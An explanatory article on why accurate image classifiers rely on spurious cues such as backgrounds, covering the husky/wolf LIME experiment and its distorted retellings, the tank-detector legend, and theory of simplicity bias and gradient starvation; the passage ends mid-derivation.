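# Spurious Background Cues and Other Human-Interpretable Failures of Accurate Vision Systems

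## What these failures are and how accuracy hides them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels, such as "wolf" or "husky". Modern classifiers score very well on standard tests, but some of their remaining mistakes look absurd to a person. Many of these mistakes occur because the program relies too much on something that usually accompanies the object, such as the snow behind a wolf, and too little on the object itself. Researchers call this a spurious correlate, a feature that occurs with the label in the collected pictures but is not part of what the label means.

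One well-documented failure involves hummingbird feeders in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million web photographs under 1,000 labels that researchers have long used to measure progress in image recognition. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found that a feeder is visible in about 15% of the training photographs labeled "hummingbird", and part of one in another 15%. The researchers then looked for real photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and kept only those that four different classifiers all labeled "hummingbird". Some of these photographs show bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also one of the 1,000 labels. Because the photographs were selected this way, they show that the error occurs but not how often.

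The failures at issue here occur in classifiers that can be accurate overall. They follow a pattern, as when feeders repeatedly cause this error, and anyone who looks at a few of the pictures can name the cue in a word. The same study found 322 such cues across 233 of the 1,000 labels, including graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". According to the study, developers would not discover the feeder error from test accuracy, because feeders appear in the training photographs only under the label "hummingbird".

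### Why a random test set inherits the problem

Developers randomly split a collection of labelled photographs into a larger training set and a smaller test set. A program repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its answers match the training labels more often. The developers then run the finished classifier on the test set, which they held back from training. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test images, of whatever kind, that the classifier labels correctly.

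A random split helps detect a classifier that has merely memorised its training photographs, because it would do badly on new ones. But the split also leaves much the same correlations in the training and test sets. If 95% of the wolves in the collection stand on snow, then about 95% of the wolves in the test set do too, and a classifier that relies on the snow will score well.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily labelled new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels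 (the moons were smaller). All three also work on test pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned.

The same thing happens at the scale of ImageNet. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the ImageNet training photographs so that each label tended to come with a particular one of 22 JPEG settings. They trained the same type of network several times, strengthening the link between label and setting each time. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test photographs recompressed in the same way, but it fell on the original test photographs once the link was fairly strong. The natural correlation between JPEG settings and labels in ImageNet is far weaker than the one they created, but the experiment shows that accuracy can rise on a test set that shares such a correlation with the training set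 while the classifier gets worse at the intended task.

### The arithmetic of a hidden failure

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs, half of wolves and half of huskies. (The figures are invented, but the choice of animals is based on a real experiment.) Most of the wolves stand on snow and most of the huskies on grass. A rule could label each photograph "wolf" if it shows snow and "husky" if it doesn't, without using any information about the animal.

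| Group | Photographs | Correct under the snow rule | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Wolves on grass | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Huskies on grass | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Huskies on snow | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A group here is the set of test images that share both a label and a value of the spurious correlate. The snow rule scores 95% overall, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is zero. In a place where half the animals of each kind stand on snow, each group has 250 of the 1,000 photographs. The rule gets 500 right, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

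Nothing about the rule has changed between the two places. Only the sizes of the groups have, and the general formula makes this plain. Write $\pi_g$ for the share of test images that belong to group $g$, and $a_g$ for the accuracy within that group. Aggregate accuracy is then

$$A = \sum_g \pi_g \, a_g .$$

For the first test set, this gives 0.475 × 1 + 0.025 × 0 + 0.475 × 1 + 0.025 × 0 = 0.95. For the second, every share is 0.25, so the sum is 0.5. A change in the group shares between training and use is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the images a system was trained on and the images it is later used on.

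A group can therefore lower aggregate accuracy by no more than its share of the test photographs, however badly the classifier does on it. Very different classifiers can also earn the same score. One that relies on the animal and errs on 5% of the photographs in every group also scores 95%, and it would keep that score in the second location. If it erred on 6%, it would rank below the snow rule on the original test.

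The Waterbirds dataset has the same four-group structure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%, show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. A group that makes up 1.2% of the pictures and has 60% accuracy lowers the average by less than half a percentage point, which few people would notice in a table of results.

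Reporting accuracy for each group can reveal these failures only if someone knows which groups matter. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that in medicine these groups are often discovered only after a system is in use. One of their examples is a model that does well on a broad disease label but fails systematically on a rare subtype that nobody had labelled separately.

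### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues call rules like the snow rule shortcuts, meaning decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. They place shortcuts within a nested series of rules, which the wolf example can illustrate. A rule that answers "wolf" whenever a picture contains a white pixel fails even on the training photographs. A rule that memorises individual photographs works on the training set but fails on the test set. The snow rule works on both but fails when the scenery changes. Only the intended solution, a rule based on the animal itself, works in all three cases.

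Geirhos and colleagues accept that the definition depends on what people intended. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer and position as the wrong one, and the unintended rule is often easier to learn. Using context is not a fault in itself, and people do it too. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore call a cue "harmful" only if it can produce the label without the object, as the feeder can.

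They also describe a variant that an ordinary test set can catch. Jets of water appear in ImageNet photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and as a result classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". The test set includes fountains, so these mistakes lower the score, but someone still has to look at the fountains separately to find out why.

### Errors of other kinds

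Most errors by accurate classifiers don't come from shortcuts. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had a panel of five experts review all 676 apparent mistakes that one large model made on about 20,000 ImageNet test photographs. In 298 cases, the model was right, the case was unclear, or the label was faulty. Of the 378 real mistakes, 78.3% were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog, and 13.8% came from spurious correlations. For example, the model answered "desktop computer" for a photograph of a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer. The panel judged about 40% of all the real mistakes to be obviously wrong to a person.

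So spurious correlations account for about 52 errors, or roughly one test photograph in 400. This low count is weak evidence that the problem is small, because it comes from ImageNet's own test set, which seldom separates a cue from its object. The group formula would predict a low number there whether or not the model relies on the cue. The same caution applies to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which used a program to sort the errors of 962 models. It counts an error as a spurious correlation when the model predicts something that often appears with the true object but is not in the picture. More hopefully, it reports that severe errors, which fit none of its categories, make up a quickly shrinking share of all errors as accuracy rises.

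Random errors are about as common for wolves on grass as for wolves on snow, so changing the background has little effect on the error rate.

Adversarial perturbations are closely related to these failures. They are changes to an image, too faint for a person to see, that an attacker computes to change a classifier's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to patterns in the data that predict the label well but are brittle and mean nothing to a human. On that account, the classifier is again using a real regularity in its training pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some perturbations use no such patterns and instead exploit the blind spots of one particular trained network.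 In either case, nobody can tell what went wrong by looking at the image. Someone also normally has to create an adversarial perturbation deliberately, whereas feeders without hummingbirds are common in gardens.

### The main types of cue

The cue in the wolf example is the background. In the standard real case, classifiers that recognise cows on grass fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a network that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

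Other objects in the scene can mislead a model just as the background can. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected errors by vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. In one error, a model mistook a person walking with ski poles for a person skiing. In another, an open umbrella led a model to answer "rainy" even though sunshine was visible.

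Another type of failure comes from relying on text, watermarks and other marks on the image. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. It combined this with the pneumonia rate at each hospital to make reasonably good predictions without much information about lungs.

The last type is the trace that a camera, scanner or software leaves in the pixels. Stojnić and colleagues found that, in a large set of web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Such traces are mostly invisible, like adversarial perturbations, but they arise without an attacker, and a person can explain them in a sentence once someone has found them.

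Larger and newer models still make these errors. Yang and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models on 124 questions with a misleading cue, and the models got 15% to 38% right, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The questions came from GPT-4o's errors, so its score of 15% is unsurprising, but the other 14 models also scored below the 41% expected from guessing.

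*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine current models on 452 photographs edited to remove one essential part of an object, such as the handlebar of a bicycle. Asked whether the part was visible, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the original photographs but only 40% to 70% of the time on the edited ones, apparently because the rest of the object suggested that the part was there. A test set containing only intact objects would not have revealed this failure. Human annotators scored 98%, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the same annotators had screened the pictures.

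### AUROC, internal tests and external tests

Medical studies often report a different measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (say, a patient with the disease) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on where the developers set the threshold between "yes" and "no".

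AUROC gives no protection against shortcuts, however. If "wolf" is the positive case and ties count as half, the snow rule has an AUROC of 0.95 on the first test set above and 0.5 on the second, the same as its accuracy. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, chosen so that the diagnosis went with the patient's sex in 95% of cases, as in the wolf example. Its AUROC was 0.79 on both the ordinary test set and a set with no link between sex and diagnosis. Those two results would have given a developer little reason to worry, but on a set with the link reversed, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

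AUROC can also measure reliance on a cue directly. Neuhaus and colleagues computed how well a classifier's score for a label separates real examples of it from pictures that contain only the cue, and averaged this over 100 cues. A large convolutional network had an ImageNet accuracy of 84.8% and scored 0.80. A vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.1%, but separated the pictures better, at 0.85. More accurate models tended to score higher across the whole comparison, but the more accurate of two models can still rely more on cues.

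Any measure of performance depends heavily on where the test images come from. An internal test uses new images from the same source as the training data, so the same correlations are present. An external test uses images from another source, such as a different hospital or nature reserve. It can expose a shortcut, but only if the cue's relationship to the label is different there. A model that identifies wolves by snow would still do well at a second reserve where photographers also find wolves in snow.

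## The husky and wolf experiment

One of the best-known examples of a classifier relying on the background is a small experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used it to test a method for explaining a classifier's predictions. They made the classifier bad on purpose, a detail many people leave out when they retell the story.

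The researchers chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed each photograph through Inception, a network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, and collected the numbers produced by one of its first layers. Layers this early mostly respond to simple things such as edges and patches of colour. The only model they trained was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each number a weight, adds everything up and turns the total into the probability of "wolf".

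On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. This was hardly surprising, since snow perfectly separated the wolves from the huskies in the 20 training photographs, and the early layer carried little information about what a wolf looks like. Ribeiro and colleagues "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to test whether people would notice the fault.

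### How LIME explains a prediction

The method they were testing is called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the inside of a classifier, only the ability to feed it pictures and record its outputs. To explain why a classifier answered "wolf" for one photograph, a program goes through five steps:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
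2. It makes many copies of the photograph, often thousands, and greys out a random subset of the patches in each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It fits a linear model to these results. This is a formula that gives each patch a weight and estimates the classifier's output by adding up the weights of the visible patches. Copies that closely resemble the original photograph count for more in the fit.
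5. It shows the user the patches with the largest positive weights.

In an example with invented figures, a photograph has only two patches, the snow and the animal. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when both patches are visible or only the animal is greyed out, and 0.2 whenever the snow is greyed out. A formula that starts at 0.2, adds 0.7 if the snow is visible and adds nothing for the animal fits all the results, so LIME would highlight the snow.

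More formally, let $x$ be the original photograph and $z$ an altered copy, and let $z'$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible in that copy. If $f(z)$ is the classifier's output and $g(z')$ is the formula's estimate of it, LIME looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

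Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as that distance grows. The researchers also limit how many patches the formula can use, so that a person can understand the result.

The "local" in LIME's name refers to the weighting by distance. No short formula can reproduce a large neural network on every picture, but one may come close for small changes to a single picture. The explanation therefore applies only to that picture. To test whether LIME finds the features a classifier uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any one product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

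LIME's patch-based explanations can't reveal every cue a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of patches can explain the label.

Van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt the husky experiment in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis. The original photographs and settings were not available, so van Busschbach collected 20 new training pictures with the same bias and trained a logistic regression directly on their pixels. The model classified seven of ten similarly biased test pictures correctly. For a wolf on snow and a husky on snow, LIME mostly highlighted snow. For a husky without snow, it highlighted nothing, because greying out patches can remove snow from a picture but can't add any. The classifier therefore labelled every copy "husky", and all the weights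 were zero.

The explanations also changed somewhat when van Busschbach repeated the random sampling or filled the hidden patches with black instead of grey. The bias towards snow was still recognisable each time, but van Busschbach warns that this variation could hide a subtler cue.

### The test with students

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky".

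The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then showed the students the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

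| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

People who already know about spurious correlations can therefore spot a planted one when they are given explanations. Nearly half of the participants suspected the snow without explanations, although they suspected other patterns too. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the same ten pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

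The experiment does not show how often classifiers rely on snow or similar cues, because the researchers planted the cue. The score of eight out of ten also reflects their choice of which photographs to show. Nor does the experiment show whether people would find a cue that nobody had planted. Snow is easy to identify because it fills a large part of the picture and everyone has a word for it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) cites later work in which explanations failed to reveal spurious cues that were not known beforehand.

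### A text classifier with an accidental cue

A text experiment in the same paper gets less attention but is better evidence about accidental cues. The task is to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are from the atheism group. The names of frequent posters also indicate which group a message came from.

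Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original messages and another of the same type on a version from which they had removed many of these words by hand. They tested both on newsgroup messages held back from training, and then on a new collection of 819 web pages per topic.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
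| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who looked only at the usual test score would have picked the wrong classifier. On the web pages, the classifier with the higher test score did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The cleaned classifier's score also fell by almost 20 percentage points, so either some misleading words remained or web pages differ from newsgroup messages in other ways.

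The researchers then showed explanations from both classifiers to crowd workers with no training in machine learning and asked which would do better in the real world. Singh's slides for a talk on the work, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, report that 89% of users chose the better one. Other workers marked words they thought a classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds of this took each series of workers about 11 minutes and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages, even though the workers didn't know those pages existed.

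The word "Posting" was an accidental cue rather than a planted one. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers for this task that would not work on other text, and participants in an earlier study had missed the problem even after reading many of a classifier's mistakes. So explanations did help people find accidental cues here. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose this collection because they knew it was flawed, and words are easier to judge than patches of a photograph. "Posting" clearly has nothing to do with religion, whereas a highlighted patch at a wolf's feet could mean that the classifier used snow, a light colour, a shadow or the paws.

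### How the story changed in the retelling

Within about a year, accounts of a talk by Singh, one of the researchers, began to omit that the husky classifier's flaw was deliberate. UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a notice from the University of California, Irvine, where Singh taught, describes a classifier that a student had made in a few hours and that "seemed to work—at first". A fuller account by UCI Applied Innovation calls it "seemingly accurate". Singh's slides present the predictions with the words "Only 1 mistake!" and later reveal a "great snow detector", but don't mention that the researchers had intended this. He may well have explained it aloud, but a listener could easily have come away thinking that the classifier's reliance on snow had surprised the researchers.

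Researchers who later cited the experiment made it sound more general. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents it as a finding that "current deep neural networks" tell wolves from huskies mainly by snow, and counts it among the cases where a classifier does well on its own test set. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes it as a limitation of a trained network that raises concerns about deployment. Neither paper mentions that the classifier was made bad on purpose. The researchers who ran the experiment trained only a logistic regression, on 20 pictures, and published no accuracy figure for it.

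Companies retelling the experiment added the missing claim that the model was accurate. Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a blog post from an AI company, describes a model with "high accuracy" and swaps the animals, so that the model associates snow with huskies. In a version from the consulting firm Capgemini, data scientists train a model for weeks until it reaches 98% accuracy, then find that it labels poodles and bulldogs as huskies because of snow and trees. A teaching sheet, FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Explainable AI* (2025), also puts the huskies in the snow and the wolves in the woods.

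Swapping the animals does no harm, because the lesson stays the same. Leaving out that the photographs were chosen to mislead the classifier matters more, because it makes the experiment look like evidence that ordinary training can produce such failures in an accurate model, which it isn't. The hummingbird feeders in ImageNet do provide that evidence, because nobody arranged those photographs to mislead a classifier.

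*Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), an article from the US national laboratory PNNL, gives yet another version of the story. In it, scientists built a program that seemed to sort huskies from wolves but "failed miserably" on a fresh batch of photographs. It turned out that most of the huskies had been indoors and most of the wolves outdoors. Neither the failed second test nor the indoor huskies come from the 2016 paper, and the plot is much closer to an older story about tanks.

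### The tank detector that learned the weather

In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does very well, even on photographs the researchers had held back, but it fails on a new set. Someone then notices that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones rather than to detect tanks.

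*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, tells this story and calls it a "legend". A book that Hubert Dreyfus published the same year repeats it without that word. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay, collects versions from several decades, which differ widely. The research takes place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. In some versions the tanks were photographed on sunny days, and in others on cloudy days. In some the cue is the time of day, and in one it is a difference in how two rolls of film were developed.

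None of these versions leads back to a study. Jeff Kaufman also searched for the source and described his search in *Detecting Tanks*. He considered a widely used dataset but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

Two recollections of the 1960s come closest. In 1991, the computer scientist Laveen Kanal wrote about a 1962–63 project at Philco-Ford to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports. Neither Kanal's recollection nor the paper he and a colleague published in 1964 mentions a failure. An earlier report from the project describes a step that removes overall brightness from the pictures, which would have made it hard for the system to rely on sunshine.

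The other recollection is from Edward Fredkin, another computer scientist, who wrote in a 2013 email that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network trained to detect tanks. He stood up afterwards and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He doesn't mention anyone checking this.

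*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the talk was about Kanal's project and that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion gradually turned it into a result. This is plausible, but the link between the two men is a guess. Fredkin remembered a "random net" that learned by training, while Kanal's group calculated its system's weights with statistical methods. No one has found a primary source for a tank detector that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. The AI Incident Database's *Report 422* still files the story under an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", although the report is a copy of the essay that calls it a legend.

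The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now commonly standardise the brightness of training pictures and add lightened and darkened copies, so a modern network would be unlikely to rely on brightness alone. That seems right for brightness, but snow and hummingbird feeders remain visible in a darker copy of a photograph.

One of the essay's real examples closely resembles the legend. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, recalled a project to sort photographs of insects into 54 classes. Each box of specimens held one class, and student workers photographed them in alcohol one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a heatmap, which marks the image regions that influenced a prediction according to an explanation method, showed that it was using the bubbles and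 ignoring the insects. Nobody had planted this cue, but a single anecdote can't establish how many such cues go unnoticed. Dietterich advised photographing specimens in random order, even when there is no particular reason to expect a problem.

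## Theory: why training settles on the background

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to lower its average loss on the training images. The loss on one image is a penalty that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. With two labels, coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the usual penalty is the logistic loss

$$\ell = \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\bigr),$$

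where $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for image $x$ and a positive score means that it answers $+1$. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a wolf from the snow behind it. If putting weight on the snow lowers the average loss, training puts weight on the snow.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers the loss in many small steps. In each step, every image pushes the weights in the direction that improves its own score, and its influence is proportional to the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. That probability starts at about 0.5 for every image. Once the classifier is 99% sure of the right answer, the probability is 0.01 and the image has a fiftieth of its original influence, a decline on which much of the theory depends.

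### A model with two features

Suppose that each photograph consists of only two numbers, an object feature $x_o$ and a background feature $x_b$:

$$x_o = y + \varepsilon_o, \qquad x_b = y + \varepsilon_b .$$

The two labels are equally common. The noise terms $\varepsilon_o$ and $\varepsilon_b$ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, respectively. The background is therefore the less noisy signal, as snow might be when the animal is small or half hidden.

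To find the best rule, compare how probable an observed value $x$ is under each label. For a feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid y=+1)}{p(x \mid y=-1)} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2x}{\sigma^2}.$$

This gives $2x_o$ for the object and $8x_b$ for the background. Because the noise terms are independent, the two add up to a score of $2x_o + 8x_b$, which weights the background four times as heavily as the object. No other rule based on $x_o$ and $x_b$ is more accurate, and these weights also minimize the average logistic loss.

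Dividing the score by two gives $s = x_o + 4x_b$. For a photograph with $y = +1$, $s$ has mean $1 + 4 = 5$ and variance $1 + 16 \times 0.25 = 5$, and the rule is right when $s$ is positive. Its accuracy is therefore $\Phi(5/\sqrt{5}) = \Phi(2.24)$, or 98.7%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the background is reversed, so that $x_b = -y + \varepsilon_b$, the mean falls to $1 - 4 = -3$ and the variance stays the same, so accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3/\sqrt{5}) = \Phi(-1.34)$, or 9.0%. The object feature alone has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, regardless of the background.

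| Rule | Background agrees with label | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Object and background, weighted 1 to 4 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Background only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Object only | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The 1-to-4 rule is more accurate overall than the object-only rule when fewer than about 16% of the test photographs have a reversed background.

In this model, the background provides information that the object lacks. In many real photographs, however, the animal is clearly visible and is enough to determine the label, so the model can't explain why a network would still rely on the background.

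### Simplicity bias

One explanation is that training finds simple rules first and then doesn't go on to find more complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if a classifier using only that feature can separate the labels with a boundary made of fewer straight pieces. A single cut based on colour might separate most swans from bears, though it would mislabel polar bears, while shape needs a more complicated boundary.

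Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and data with two features that each fully determine the label. The rest of the input is noise. Along the first feature, one cut separates the labels. Along the second, one label sits in the middle and the other on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts. They proved that after a few steps of training, the network has almost no test error and relies almost entirely on the first feature. The weight on the second feature barely moves from its random starting value.

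They also built a version from pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the digits at random reduced their accuracy to chance, but swapping the vehicles had no effect. One of these networks told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicle task was not too hard for it.

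In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while several complex features predicted it perfectly. Small networks trained on all of them relied only on the simple one and scored about 95%. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100%. Networks can therefore use a simple feature instead of more accurate complex ones, at least on data that researchers constructed to test this.

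Shah and colleagues hypothesise that snow or grass is "simple" in this sense. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) came closer to real backgrounds in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by studying availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from an image. They trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the network relied on it. When the circle was large enough, the network relied on it more than the best possible rule would, even when its colour indicated the label less reliably than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may partly explain why networks rely on them. The study found little bias towards more available features in purely linear models, but the bias appeared with a single nonlinear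 layer and grew as the researchers added layers.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network comes to rely on. Gradient starvation is an account of why the network never comes to rely on the other feature as much, and it follows from the fact that images influence training less once the network classifies them well. Suppose a network learns to recognize wolves by the snow first. It soon becomes confident about every wolf on snow, and those photographs then hardly change the weights. Most of them also show what a wolf looks like, but that information no longer has much effect on training.

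The term comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, who used it in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. The fuller theory is the work of Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*. They assumed two labels, two features that influence each other during training, and a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. Theorists call this last condition the neural tangent kernel regime. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of the features, with $s_1 > s_2$, and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

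$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0 .$$

In words, strengthening the dominant feature weakens the final response to the other one.

Their toy case has two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that follows both crescents. If the researchers shift the points slightly so that a straight line can just separate the classes, the network learns to separate them using only their horizontal position. Longer training and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curve, but a penalty on large output scores did. This penalty keeps the network from becoming too confident, which preserves the influence of examples it already classifies correctly, so the result supports the proposed mechanism.

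Real networks change their internal features as they learn, which the wide-network assumption rules out. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a similar result without this assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, for a two-layer network trained with a standard form of gradient descent. In their data, the true signal consists of two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they match, so neither number alone helps predict the label. A third number, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and then nearly stops learning the true signal. Its accuracy ends up close to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and close to zero where it doesn't. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to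 learn the signal if there were no shortcut.

That proof holds only if the exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. If their share is fixed, the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches how often it is right, which is 90% if one example in ten is an exception. The exceptions still influence the weights at that point. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned the true signal but kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. *Complexity Matters* (2024), an earlier, mainly experimental study, also found separate subnetworks and shortcuts that training does not erase.

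LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised single neuron, in which the true signal grows at a rate of

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning the signal takes more than four times as long in the second case. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) adds that as the images that fit the shortcut lose influence, the exceptions gain relative influence, which in capable models can be enough to overcome simplicity bias. Starvation may therefore delay learning for a long time or prevent it permanently, depending on how many exceptions there are and how long training lasts.

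### Geometric and statistical skews

A network can also rely on the background when the object feature is just as simple and completely reliable. To explain this, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks that rule out the usual explanations. In these tasks, the object determines the label perfectly and looks the same in training and in use. The background takes only two values, such as grass and sand, is a separate input, and is unrelated to the object's appearance once the label is known.

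The analysis is about linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training images, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training image. Equivalently, this classifier has the smallest weights among those that give every training image a score of at least 1 in the right direction.

In the simplest case, cows have object value $+1$, camels have $-1$, and each animal can stand on grass or sand. These four combinations form the corners of a rectangle. The max-margin boundary runs straight between the cows and the camels and gives the background no weight, however rare cows on sand are. This model must therefore leave out some property of real images that leads classifiers to use the background.

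One missing element is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. In real image data, they found, it takes larger weights to separate a larger number of images, perhaps because a larger collection includes more awkward cases. Using the object alone for all the cows and camels therefore requires large weights. It is cheaper to use the background for the majority and only enough of the object features to handle the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions by the object alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. With background values of $+1$ and $-1$, the weight on the background satisfies

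$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1 .$$

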